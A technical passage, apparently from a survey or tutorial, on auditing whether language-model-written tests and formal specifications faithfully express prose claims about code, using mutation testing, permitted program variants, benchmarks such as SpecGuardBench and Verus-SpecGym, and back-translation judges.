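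The researchers sorted 900 of GPT-4's postconditions by what they checked. Nearly half included a check on the result's type, for example that it is an integer, and these rejected only 27% of the faulty programs on average. Postconditions that equated a result with an arithmetic expression rejected 89%.

The correctness figures depend on how thorough the reference tests are. The researchers inspected the 900 postconditions by hand and found that the tests had wrongly accepted only about 1% of them. With the much smaller test suite of HumanEval, the benchmark that EvalPlus extends, the corresponding error in GPT-4's ten-attempt results would have been 7%.

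These scores also don't account for the translator's choice of scenario. A postcondition is a general check, and the benchmark ran it on hundreds of inputs. A translator that had to choose one input would generally kill fewer mutants with the same check.

### Results on real projects

Methods from real software are harder. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 documented methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. Each method has about 24 mutants on average. Mutation operators produced some, and a small language model produced the others by rewriting a single line. Zhang and Zhai call a set of postconditions complete only if it passes on the original and kills every mutant, which is a much stricter measure than an average score.

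| Model | Correct, from comment | Complete, from comment | Correct, from comment and code | Complete, from comment and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 17.7% | 52.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3% | 15.0% | 65.0% | 23.7% |

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the comparison still matters for auditors. Claude's assertions were correct more often, while GPT-5's were complete more often. An auditor who only ran the assertions on the original program would prefer Claude, but one who also ran them on mutants might not.

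Both models scored higher on completeness when given the code. But the code in this benchmark is always correct, so a model that copies the code's behaviour into a postcondition gets full credit.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by hand. In 54% of them, the main cause was misuse of the specification language. Specification languages have notation for the state before a call, and the models often applied it to things that did not exist until after the call. A short guide to the grammar raised Claude's correctness from 62.9% to 81.4%, averaged over all settings, but raised its completeness only from 20.7% to 28.3%.

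Another 34% required something that neither the documentation nor the code supported. For example, one function was documented as removing repeated and trailing underscores from a name. Claude's postcondition also ruled out underscores at the start, so it would reject some correct outputs.

They also looked at 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had missed a mutant. In 78% of these, the constraint on the return value was too loose. For a function that computes the distance between two vectors, one set required a non-negative number that is zero exactly when the vectors are equal, which is true of any distance. A mutant that started its sum at one instead of zero when the vectors differed therefore passed. In another 16% of the cases, the postconditions did not check for a change to an object's state.

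These results depend on which mutants are used. Among sets of Java postconditions written from comments, about 20% of those that killed all the operator-made mutants missed at least one that the language model had made. Of the sets that killed all the model-made mutants, 7% missed at least one operator-made mutant. The number of mutants also matters, because killing all of them is easier when there are few. With a random tenth of the mutants, GPT-5's overall completeness would have been 33% instead of 26%. An auditor who reports such a rate should also report how many mutants there were and how they were made.

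### Labelled outputs instead of mutated programs

The auditor can also test a check without running the program it was written for, by giving it an input and an output already labeled correct or incorrect. For `dedupe` and the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the output [3, 1, 2] is correct, and the outputs of M1, M2 and M3 are incorrect. T1's check accepts all four outputs and T2's accepts only the correct one, just as when the mutants ran. T3's check doesn't fit this format because half of it tests what the call does to `xs`, which a list of outputs doesn't record.

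Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used the method on specifications in Dafny. These may contain statements about all possible values, which a computer cannot simply run, so Lahiri had Dafny's verifier decide whether a specification accepted a given output. Each specification had to accept the correct output of every test, and its score was the share of altered outputs it rejected. Each test had up to five altered outputs, made by changes such as dropping an element from a list.

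One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer contains 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and none to appear twice, but it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so it accepted [4] alone. It scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it as strong. On the 64 specifications that Lahiri's tool could process, the scores mostly agreed with the human labels, and some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the benchmark. For example, one test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

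Random alterations tend to produce obviously wrong outputs. Agarwal and colleagues found a better source of incorrect outputs for Verus-SpecGym, which tests whether agents can turn programming problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Its 581 problems come from the competition site Codeforces. After a contestant's program has passed the official tests, a rival can submit a "hack", an input designed to make the program fail. The site checks that the input is valid, runs the program on it and checks the result. Each hack therefore supplies labelled cases, and the incorrect outputs come from faulty programs that contestants wrote.

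The cases form four groups:

| Group | Correct verdict | Mean number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | Accept | 80 |
| Invalid inputs | Reject | 21 |
| Correct outputs | Accept | 78 |
| Incorrect outputs | Reject | 55 |

A specification counts as faithful only if it gives the correct verdict on every case. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could try its draft on three sample cases, all of which a faithful specification should accept. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

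If the benchmark had left out the two "reject" groups and contained only cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. One problem asks for a range of whole numbers to be split into pairs with no common factor above 1. The model's specification required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. Outputs from two hacks contained this pair and exposed the mistake. A randomly altered output might well have missed it, since changing one number would probably have broken another rule, such as the one that each number appears exactly once.

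GPT-5.3-Codex usually made these mistakes on problems it could solve. The researchers could check its own programs for 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them. It was also inconsistent across three runs, writing faithful specifications for 56% to 58% of the problems in each run but succeeding in all three on only 35%.

Running the specifications also found errors that a model missed when it read them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 (26%) of the 191 that had failed on at least one case and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every case. Some of those 26 may have had faults that the cases did not reveal, but the 49 acceptances were clearly errors.

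A check can pass by luck if there are only a few labelled cases. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated scores for smaller samples, the scores fell steeply over the first few cases and had mostly levelled off by 25 to 50 cases per group. Simple claims about one return value may need fewer cases than the problems in that study, which have complicated inputs and often allow many correct answers.

### High scores from the wrong mutants

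T1 scored 0 of 3 on M1, M2 and M3, but standard mutation operators would give it a much higher score. They might replace the return value of `dedupe` with `None`, reverse the condition to `if x in out`, or delete the call to `append`. These mutants return `None` or an empty list, so T1 kills all three. It scores 100% even though it doesn't check order or repetition, because none of these mutants returns the right elements in the wrong order.

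One of those kills comes from a crash rather than a failed assertion. When `dedupe` returns `None`, `set(ys)` raises an error and the test stops before it compares anything. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* points out that mutation tools commonly count this as a kill. The auditor should leave such crashes out of the score.

That study shows how much a general score can hide. Four models wrote tests for 895 Java functions, chosen from the most complex 5% of a large sample. The researchers then changed one behaviour of a function at a time, for instance by emptying a `catch` block, which handles an exception, and gave no credit for accidental crashes. They compared the results with those of PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java. A `throw` statement raises an exception, and a `default` case covers the values that the other cases leave out.

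| Part of the function | Share for which PIT made a mutant | Score with PIT's mutants | Score with targeted mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` condition | 93.0% | 0.927 | 0.448 |
| `default` case | 44.7% | 0.449 | 0.312 |
| `catch` block | 45.3% | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| `throw` statement | 1.4% | Too few to score | 0.475 |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers made two mutants of each `if` condition, one always true and one always false, and gave a test half credit if it killed only one. With PIT's mutants, killing any one was enough for full credit. For the `catch` blocks and `default` cases, the two scores also cover different sets of code. The table therefore doesn't show that PIT's scores are wrong by these amounts.

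The row for `throw` statements matters most for an audit of claims. Documentation often says that a method throws an exception for a bad argument, and PIT made almost no mutants that would make such a claim false. A test suite could therefore have a high PIT score even if its test of the exception was useless.

The tests also checked return values unevenly. They failed on 84% of the changes to return values overall, but on only 53 of the 163 changes that replaced a returned object with one of the same type built from default values. Many tests apparently checked that an object was returned but not what it contained. This would be a serious weakness in a test of a claim such as "returns a new line with reversed direction".

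Unusual inputs were often missing. The tests tried a null argument in 35% of the cases where one was possible, an empty one in 39% and a negative number in 24%, compared with over 93% for each of the two Boolean values. The models in the study worked from the code. A translator may do better because it works from a claim, which can specify the input to use, such as an empty list.

Mutants can also be relevant to the claim but unlike the mistakes programmers make. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes two ways to check for this. One is to see whether tests that reveal a real bug also kill the mutants. The other is to measure the share of mutants that are coupled with real bugs, meaning roughly that the same tests detect both. Endres and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters, since almost every model and prompt scored lower on natural mistakes than on the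 full set including deliberate errors.

They also tried their method on 525 historical bugs in Java projects. For 64 of the bugs (12%), at least one postcondition from GPT-4 or StarChat distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one. This is far below the scores on EvalPlus, but the comparison is unfair because the Java methods were more complex, many postconditions did not compile, and a comment may not mention the behaviour that went wrong.

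Zhang and Zhai point out that a repaired method usually comes with only one faulty version, which is too few to show how tightly a postcondition constrains the method. Mutation can produce dozens of faulty versions. Zhao and colleagues tested whether mutants are an adequate substitute for real bugs, using over 100,000 tests that 11 models had written for 318 methods with known bugs. They conclude that mutation scores can be informative for comparing models when the code given to the models is correct. An auditor can therefore use the scores to compare two translators on the same claims and mutants, but a score of 85% does not mean that the tests will catch 85% of real faults.

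## Breaking one claim at a time and keeping versions that should pass

Mutation testing gives T2 and T3 the same score, although only T2 is faithful, and it discards faithful tests of false claims. A stricter audit solves both problems by choosing programs to suit each claim. The auditor builds one program that violates only that claim, and at least one permitted variant, which is a changed program that still satisfies the claim. A faithful test rejects the violating program and accepts the original and every permitted variant.

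### Completing the `dedupe` example

The permitted variant V1 returns the right list but empties its input:

```python
def v1(xs):                # V1: right list, but xs ends up empty
    out = dedupe(xs)
    xs.clear()
    return out
```

For [3, 1, 3, 2], V1 returns [3, 1, 2], so T2 accepts V1. T3 rejects V1 because `xs` is now empty, but this rejection is a false alarm.

Ordinary mutation testing would credit T3 for this mistake. V1 behaves differently from `dedupe`, so it is not an equivalent mutant. Adding it to M1, M2 and M3 would give T3 a score of 4 out of 4 and T2 a score of 3 out of 4, ranking the unfaithful test above the faithful one. The stricter audit avoids this because the auditor decides whether each program satisfies the claim before running any tests.

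Suppose the explanation also includes a second claim, that `dedupe` leaves `xs` unchanged. A faithful test of it is:

```python
xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]
dedupe(xs)
assert xs == [3, 1, 3, 2]    # T4
```

V1, a permitted variant for the first claim, can serve as the violating program for this second claim. M1, which returns the elements in sorted order, violates the first claim and is a permitted variant for the second.

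| Program | Claim about order | Claim about `xs` | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dedupe` | True | True | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| M1 | False | True | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| V1 | True | False | Pass | Fail | Fail |

T2 passes exactly where the claim about order is true, and T4 passes exactly where the claim about `xs` is true. T3 matches neither column because it tests both claims at once.

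The violating program must break only one claim. A program that empties `xs` and returns an empty list breaks both the claim about `xs` and the claim about order, and T4 rejects it without checking the returned list. If the auditor used this program as the violation of the claim about order, T4 would seem to test the order.

*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) judged mutants against a single requirement, which had to be a formal property of a simulation model. In *RESTestBench*, Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to prose requirements for three web services, writing 228 mutants by hand for 106 requirements. One mutant returns the right list of users but gives each user someone else's email address, so a test that checks only that the addresses are present will miss it.

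The auditor has to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, because a test that always fails detects every violation and one that always passes never raises a false alarm. The faithfulness rate, which is the share of tests that detect every violation without raising a false alarm, is zero for either kind.

### Building the programs

Breaking only one requirement takes care. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents write test suites from long specifications of 165 command-line applications. They made each mutant by having a coding agent change the program so that one chosen reference test would fail. At first, only 32% of the mutants failed just the chosen test. The researchers then selected the best candidates and had an agent edit them further, which raised the share to 73%.

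A mutant that fails only one test may break a single requirement, or it may go wrong only on that test's exact input. In the database tool Skeema, a port number in the host name should override a separate port setting. One mutant broke this rule only for ports 3307 and 3308, the numbers in the reference test, so a good test with other numbers would have missed it. Another mutant changed the rule itself and failed for any two conflicting ports. Egashira and colleagues told their agent to write mutants like the second one, and they removed mutants tied to specific inputs. A program that returned the wrong order only for [3, 1, 3, 2] would be a poor violation of the claim about `dedupe` for the same reason.

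An auditor who works with labelled outputs can also break one requirement at a time. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned problem descriptions into formal specifications in the language Lean. Their system splits a description into requirements and alters correct outputs so that each violates one chosen requirement. One problem, for example, is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In [1, 2] both numbers occur once, so the answer 2 breaks only the rule for ties. If a specification accepts that answer, its clause about ties needs repair. With this system, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct specifications for 86.6% of the problems, compared with 73.8% when it received test results that were not linked to separate requirements.

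Permitted variants also need checking, because they may violate the claim. The common Python shortcut for removing repeats, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, gives the same result as `dedupe` for numbers and strings, but raises an error if `xs` contains other lists, because a list cannot be a dictionary key. If the claim covers every list, the shortcut violates it, and a test on `[[1], [1]]` correctly rejects it. The auditor can drop this variant or restrict the claim to numbers and strings before giving it to the translator.

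The most useful variants differ from the original in ways that a careless test might reject. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a test may depend on the exact interface or message of the reference implementation, and so reject a different correct program. For a claim that a method raises an error, one permitted variant could raise the same error with different wording.

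### Making a false claim true

Suppose the original program P does not behave as the claim describes in the test's scenario s, so C(P, s) is false. By definition, a faithful test must then fail on P. To find out whether it fails for the right reason, the auditor writes a version P′ that satisfies the claim in every scenario and checks whether the test passes on P′.

| | Claim true of P | Claim false of P |
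|---|---|---|
| **Must pass** | P and the permitted variants | P′ and its permitted variants |
| **Must fail** | A program built to violate the claim | P, and other programs that violate the claim |

For the false claim that `dedupe` returns elements in order of last appearance, P′ is `dedupe_last`. The table below shows five tests a translator might write for the input [3, 1, 3, 2]. It also includes M1 as a second program that violates the claim.

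| The test requires | `dedupe` returns [3, 1, 2] | `dedupe_last` returns [1, 3, 2] | M1 returns [1, 2, 3] | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `== [1, 3, 2]` (F1) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Faithful |
| `== [3, 1, 2]` (F2) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Copied from the program |
| The right set of elements (T1) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Too weak |
| `== [2, 1, 3]` | Fail | Fail | Fail | Misread as reverse order |
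| `!= [3, 1, 2]` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Rejects one wrong answer only |

In ordinary mutation testing, F2 would pass on `dedupe`, kill M1, M2 and M3 and earn a perfect score, despite confirming a false claim.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the same rule for formal proof in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* A faithful specification should fail verification if the program is wrong. They gave models a programming problem and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. They call a specification that wrongly passes "weak" if it leaves room for the fault, as T1 does, and "misled" if it describes the faulty behaviour, as F2 does. Both kinds occurred among the specifications for 903 incorrect programs, and more elaborate prompting did not get rid of them.

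The last row of the table shows why `dedupe` and `dedupe_last` are not enough. The test gives the right result on both, but it would accept any list except [3, 1, 2], including an empty one. Running the test on M1 exposes this flaw.

Tests written from bug reports can accept incorrect repairs. A bug report describes behaviour that the current program lacks, so researchers usually require the test to fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra that was leaving out brackets in some fractions. One generated test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text, so it met the usual requirement but also accepted an incorrect repair.

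The study measured how much such tests matter by giving generated tests to an agent that repairs bugs. It divided 1,104 tests that met the usual requirement at the median, based on how many plausible but wrong repairs each test accepted. The stricter half raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. With the laxer half, the rate stayed at 69.5%.

In an audit, P′ should be written by a person or by a different model from the one that writes the test, and it should change only what the claim requires. When one agent in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* wrote both the repair and the test, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors had been independent. An agent that misunderstands a bug report can evidently put the same mistake into both, and the test then passes on the faulty repair.

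Some false claims cannot be true of any program. For example, no program can return each distinct element of [3, 1, 3, 2] once and also return as many elements as it received. A test that always fails on a list with repeated elements is therefore technically faithful to this claim. The auditor should keep such claims in a separate group and judge their tests by reading the tests.

### How SpecGuardBench builds its tasks

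SpecGuardBench (Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) applies the stricter audit to coding agents. Its 291 tasks come from 30 features of 13 Python projects, and each task contains a single requirement copied from a feature's description. The agent writes scenarios and a check that must give the right verdict in any scenario. The researchers then run the check on the correct implementation, one program that violates the requirement, and at least one permitted variant.

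Claude Opus 5 split each feature's description into requirements that a program could violate separately. For each requirement, it wrote a violating program and a witness, which is a set of scenarios meant to produce different results in that program and the correct one. The researchers discarded the program if the project's own tests caught it or if the witness showed no difference. GPT-5.6-sol then judged three times whether the difference was a real violation, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

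The program also had to satisfy every other requirement of the feature. The researchers ran it on the witnesses for neighbouring requirements, meaning those whose code overlaps with the code for the requirement it violates. They then used GPT-5.6-sol to judge it against all the other requirements, again by majority vote. A program that passed both checks could serve as a violation of one requirement and a permitted variant for its neighbours, as V1 does for the two claims about `dedupe`. The researchers kept a requirement only if at least one neighbour's program had passed too.

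Two of the researchers checked 50 tasks by hand. They agreed on 94.7% of their individual judgements, and their final labels matched the models' decisions on 98% of the tasks. With one error in 50, the true share of mislabelled tasks could be as high as about 10%.

One task comes from the astronomy library astropy, where a method should raise a `TypeError` for any value that is not `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object. The violating program also accepts numbers, but it still passed the project's tests because none of them used a number. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a faithful check, which requires the error for forbidden values and accepts any outcome for values of the allowed types, even an error for a string that names no known cosmology. The requirement does not cover values of the allowed types, so a check that required a particular result for them could have raised a false alarm.

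Other violations are harder to catch. The violating program for seaborn's `Plot.on` returns a copy of the plot, as it should, but also changes the original. A check that only confirms that the result is a new object misses this. In the machine learning tool MLflow, a violating program replaces the caller's settings with the defaults. Even a good check misses this if no scenario supplies any settings.

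### Results of the audit

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Both conditions met | Rejected the violation and a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 11.3% |

The last column is the detection rate minus the share of tasks that met both conditions. It shows how much of each model's apparent success came from checks that were too strict.

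GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate is almost 8 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its false alarm rate is also about 8 points higher. The two models differ by 1 point in faithfulness, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

The permitted variants exposed most of the false alarms. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checks raised false alarms on 21 but rejected the correct implementation, which the model had seen, on only 4. For GLM-5.3 the figures were 12 and 0. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's checks raised false alarms on 23 tasks and rejected the correct implementation on 15 of them.

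Zhong and colleagues attribute every false alarm to the check, because a faithful check accepts a correct program in any scenario. To tell whether weak checks or weak scenarios caused the missed violations, they reran the checks on the witness scenarios where possible. The checks then caught about two thirds of the violations GPT-5.6-sol had missed and half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, but only about a quarter of those Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had missed. Even if the scenarios caused every miss that the researchers could not rerun, they would account for at most 33% to 42% of each agent's failures, so the checks caused most of the failures.

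Allowing more model calls did not solve the problem. The main experiment allowed 80 calls per task. GPT-5.6-sol did equally well with 30, and Claude Opus 5's faithfulness barely changed. The other two agents often failed to finish within 30 calls. With 50, they submitted work on 95% of tasks, but that work was no more likely to be faithful. Its faithfulness improved only when the limit rose from 50 to 80, and for GLM-5.3 this was because false alarms became rarer, not because it detected more violations.

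### A violating program as the reference

In the main experiment, the agents could see a correct program. Zhong and colleagues reran the sample of 100 tasks with the violating program instead. In both experiments, the agents were told to follow the requirement, but not whether the program satisfied it. Each cell below gives the rate with the correct program, then the rate with the violating one.

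| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Rejected the correct implementation | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 21% → 37% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 19% → 38% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 23% → 48% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 12% → 24% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points. When their own checks rejected the program they were testing, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the check was wrong. Their final checks often accepted the violating program, and their detection rates fell by more than 30 points. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always concluded that the program was wrong. Their detection rates hardly changed, but their checks rejected the correct implementation much more often because they included conditions that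 were not in the requirement.

A translator that can see the code and receives a false claim is in the same position. The violating program corresponds to `dedupe`, and the correct implementation to `dedupe_last`. Claude Opus 5 would have failed to refute 67 of 100 such claims. GPT-5.6-sol would have refuted 78, but in 32 of those cases its check also rejected a program that satisfies the requirement. The verdict "false" would have been correct in those cases, but the same check could also have rejected a true claim.

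Kogler and colleagues found a similar effect with ten older models. Each model wrote a test from a requirement, ran it on the web service and could revise it up to three times. Every model's tests killed fewer mutants when that service was faulty, and the drop was larger for vague requirements than for precise ones. With precise requirements, four models did better writing the test in one step, without contacting the service, than revising it against a faulty service. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, killed 92% of the mutants with its one-step tests.

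### What the rates leave out

No auditor can run a test on every program that satisfies a claim, so the faithfulness rate is an upper bound. Suppose a test of `dedupe` requires the output to be [3, 1, 2] and to be a new list rather than `xs` itself, but the claim includes only the first condition. V1 returns a new list, so it doesn't expose the error. A version that removes the repeats from `xs` and returns `xs` would expose it, because that version satisfies the claim but fails the test. Running the test on many programs that satisfy the claim would reveal more of these extra requirements than running it on one or two.

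The upper bound also depends on correct labels. If a supposed violation actually satisfies the requirement, a faithful check will accept it and the audit will count it as missed. The hand check suggests that this is rare in SpecGuardBench. The bound applies only to faithfulness. Every violation had to get past the project's own tests, so the agents might well detect a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

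Two of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested also helped build the tasks. They come from different companies, so one model's misreading is less likely to have determined a label. But a requirement stayed in the benchmark only if both models accepted its violation, which probably removed some ambiguous requirements. Translators may make more mistakes on the ambiguous claims in real explanations.

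The permitted variants are also all of one kind, since each breaks a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. They can reveal a check that requires something from elsewhere in the description, much as V1 does, but they are less suited to revealing one that requires a particular algorithm or the exact wording of a message. An auditor should therefore add variants with different algorithms or message wording.

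The biggest difference from auditing explanations is that a translator doesn't have to see an implementation, whereas Zhong and colleagues' agents always did. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write Java checks from requirements alone. The checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, though the study covered only 10 bugs. Hiding a correct program also seems to do little harm. When Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program as well as the specification, the share of its tests that passed on that program rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

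A translator that hasn't seen the code can still raise false alarms by guessing. In Kogler and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes expected the conventional error code 422 where the service correctly returned 400.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that write tests without seeing the code that implements the requirement. The agent with the most passing tests produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of its attempts both passed and killed every mutant that the developers' own test killed.

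The second figure understates how faithful these tests were, because the developers' tests often check more than the requirement states. In 25 cases from the software kit for the Algorand blockchain, the requirement mentions only a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compares the whole response. A test that checks only those fields is faithful to the requirement but is scored as incomplete. One of the researchers revised 17 of these requirements to say that the whole response had to match. The number of GPT-6 Luna's tests that killed all the necessary mutants then rose from 2 to 14.

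## Translating the test back into prose

Building a violating program and permitted variants for every claim is slow, and the auditor may not think of the variant that would expose a particular mistake. Back-translation needs no extra programs. One language model, the describer, writes in plain English what the test requires. A second model, the judge, compares that description with the claim. If the translator left a condition out or added one, the two texts should differ.

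The method also works on tests that never ran, such as the one with the missing CSV file, and on tests of false claims, because neither model's task requires knowing whether the program is correct. Its weakness is that both steps rely on a language model to read accurately.

### What each model should see

The model that translates the test back into prose must not see the original claim. As Amster and colleagues explain, a model that has just read a request to sort a list is biased towards concluding that the specification describes sorting. Withholding the claim is safer than telling the model to ignore it, since the model may fail to follow that instruction.

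The claim can still leak through the test itself. Translators usually give their tests helpful names and comments, and T1 might arrive like this:

```python
def test_keeps_order_of_first_appearance():
    # repeated elements should appear once
    xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    assert set(ys) == {1, 2, 3}
```

The name and the comment restate the claim, but the assertion checks neither order nor repetition. A describer could easily copy them and report that the test checks both. Even the name `dedupe` suggests that the result has no duplicates. The auditor should therefore remove comments, test names and assertion messages, and rename the function and the variables:

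```python
a = [3, 1, 3, 2]
b = f(a)
assert set(b) == {1, 2, 3}
```

An accurate description is now "for the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the result contains the values 1, 2 and 3 and no others". It mentions neither order nor duplicates, so the judge can see that two of the claim's conditions are missing.

Some names have to stay, such as `set`, `sorted` and the class of an expected exception, because the describer needs them to interpret a Python test. If the test calls a helper function, the describer should get the helper's code, or it will guess what the helper does from its name.

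Leaks of this kind have affected published work. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Clover*, an early back-translation system, that GPT-4 sometimes wrote correct code from incomplete documentation, and that a descriptive function signature could reveal a lot, so they replaced the function names with generic ones. Amster and colleagues found a different leak in an early version of their experiment. Each item's identifier recorded how they had made the item, and the back-translation prompts included it while the rival method's prompt did not. They fixed the prompts and reran everything.

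The judge should see the claim, the description and any nearby text that limits the claim, such as an earlier sentence that the list contains only numbers. It is less clear whether it should also see the test, because it could then correct a bad description. In the experiments by Amster and colleagues, described below, showing the judge the test made the results worse.

### Comparing a general claim with one example

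For most unit tests, the judge should not require the claim and the description to mean the same thing. The claim about `dedupe` covers every list, while T2 requires only that the result for [3, 1, 3, 2] be [3, 1, 2]. T2 is faithful to the claim but not equivalent to it, so a judge that requires equivalence will wrongly reject it.

A better approach is to ask about each direction of implication separately. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, did this for mathematics. They had a coding agent translate a textbook into Lean, then used language models to audit the result along with two other large Lean projects. Their judge answers two questions before it gives a verdict:

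1. Does the formal statement imply the textbook statement?
2. Does the textbook statement imply the formal statement?

If both answers are yes, the translation is faithful. If only the first is yes, the formal statement is stronger than the original, which is acceptable because the textbook result still follows from it. If the first answer is no, the translation normally fails. For example, one theorem in the book concerns matrices of any size n, but the agent proved it only for n from 1 to 7. The judge correctly rejected this because seven cases don't establish the general result.

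For a test made from an example, the priorities are reversed. Covering only some cases is normal, but a test that is stronger than the claim raises false alarms. The claim should imply the description, and the description needs to imply the claim only for the test's own input. Let D(P) mean that program P behaves as the description requires, and let s₀ be the test's scenario. The judge then answers these questions:

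1. If C(P, s) holds for every scenario s the claim covers, must D(P) hold? If not, the test can raise a false alarm.
2. If D(P) holds, must C(P, s₀) hold? If not, the test can miss a violation in its own scenario.

Together these are the definition of a faithful test, applied to the description instead of the code.

| Description of what the test requires for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Claim implies description | Description implies claim for this input | Diagnosis |
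|---|---|---|---|
| The result contains 1, 2 and 3 and no other values (T1) | Yes | No | Too weak |
| The result is [3, 1, 2] (T2) | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| The result is [3, 1, 2] and the input list is unchanged (T3) | No | Yes | Too strong |
| The result is [1, 3, 2] | No | No | Wrong property |

T1 shows why the first question is not enough. Any program that satisfies the claim returns the right values, so the claim implies T1's description. But the claim would also imply the description of a test that checks nothing.

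The same questions work for false claims. The claim that `dedupe` uses the order of last appearance implies a result of [1, 3, 2], so the judge can accept F1 and reject F2, which expects [3, 1, 2], without running `dedupe_last`. But the questions don't reveal a poorly chosen input. A test that expects [1, 2, 3] for [1, 2, 2, 3] gets a yes to both questions, although it can't distinguish first from last appearance.

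Equivalence is still the right standard when the test covers everything the claim does, for instance when the claim concerns a single input. When the translator writes several tests for one claim, the auditor can adapt another rule from Meek and colleagues, whose judge considers separate theorems together if they divide one textbook theorem into cases. The auditor can then ask the second question about the whole set of tests, replacing s₀ with all their scenarios. The auditor should still ask the first question about each test separately, because one test that is too strong is enough to fail a correct program.

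Models make mistakes about the direction of implication even with a detailed rubric. Meek and colleagues warned their judge that an extra assumption makes a theorem weaker, since the theorem then covers fewer cases, but the errors they found were still about direction. In a unit test, an extra condition in the set-up likewise narrows what the test covers, while an extra assertion makes the test harder to pass.

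One judge applied the rubric to the Lean code directly, and another applied it to a blind back-translation. The first rejected 42%, 25% and 18% of the statements in the three projects, and the second rejected 40%, 26% and 19%. But the two agreed on only 73% to 78% of individual statements. Judges with these rejection rates would agree on about 52%, 62% and 70% by chance. An auditor could therefore get similar totals from both methods but quite different lists of bad tests.

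### Blind description compared with a direct judge

A direct judge reads the claim and the test together and gives a verdict in one step. This is simpler and uses less compute than back-translation, so the second model is justified only if it improves the verdicts. But direct judges make serious mistakes. The one that Agarwal and colleagues tried on Verus-SpecGym accepted 26% of the specifications that had failed when run.

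Sun and colleagues tested back-translation but did not compare it with a direct judge. GPT-4 described the Dafny contracts of 60 short textbook programs, then compared its descriptions with the original documentation. It accepted all 60 correct contracts but rejected only 24 of 60 that the researchers had deliberately weakened. When they ran the check ten times and accepted a contract if it passed any attempt, the number of weakened contracts rejected fell to 13. GPT-4 was good at noticing contradictions but often overlooked missing or added information, which is how T1 and T3 go wrong. The complete system, which made five other checks, rejected every incorrect example.

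Amster and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal text meant to express it. The formal texts are 362 Dafny contracts, based on the programs from *Clover*, and 2,872 competition problems stated in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The two sides agree in 1,854 pairs and disagree in the other 1,380, usually because the researchers had altered the formal text, for instance by negating it or changing a number.

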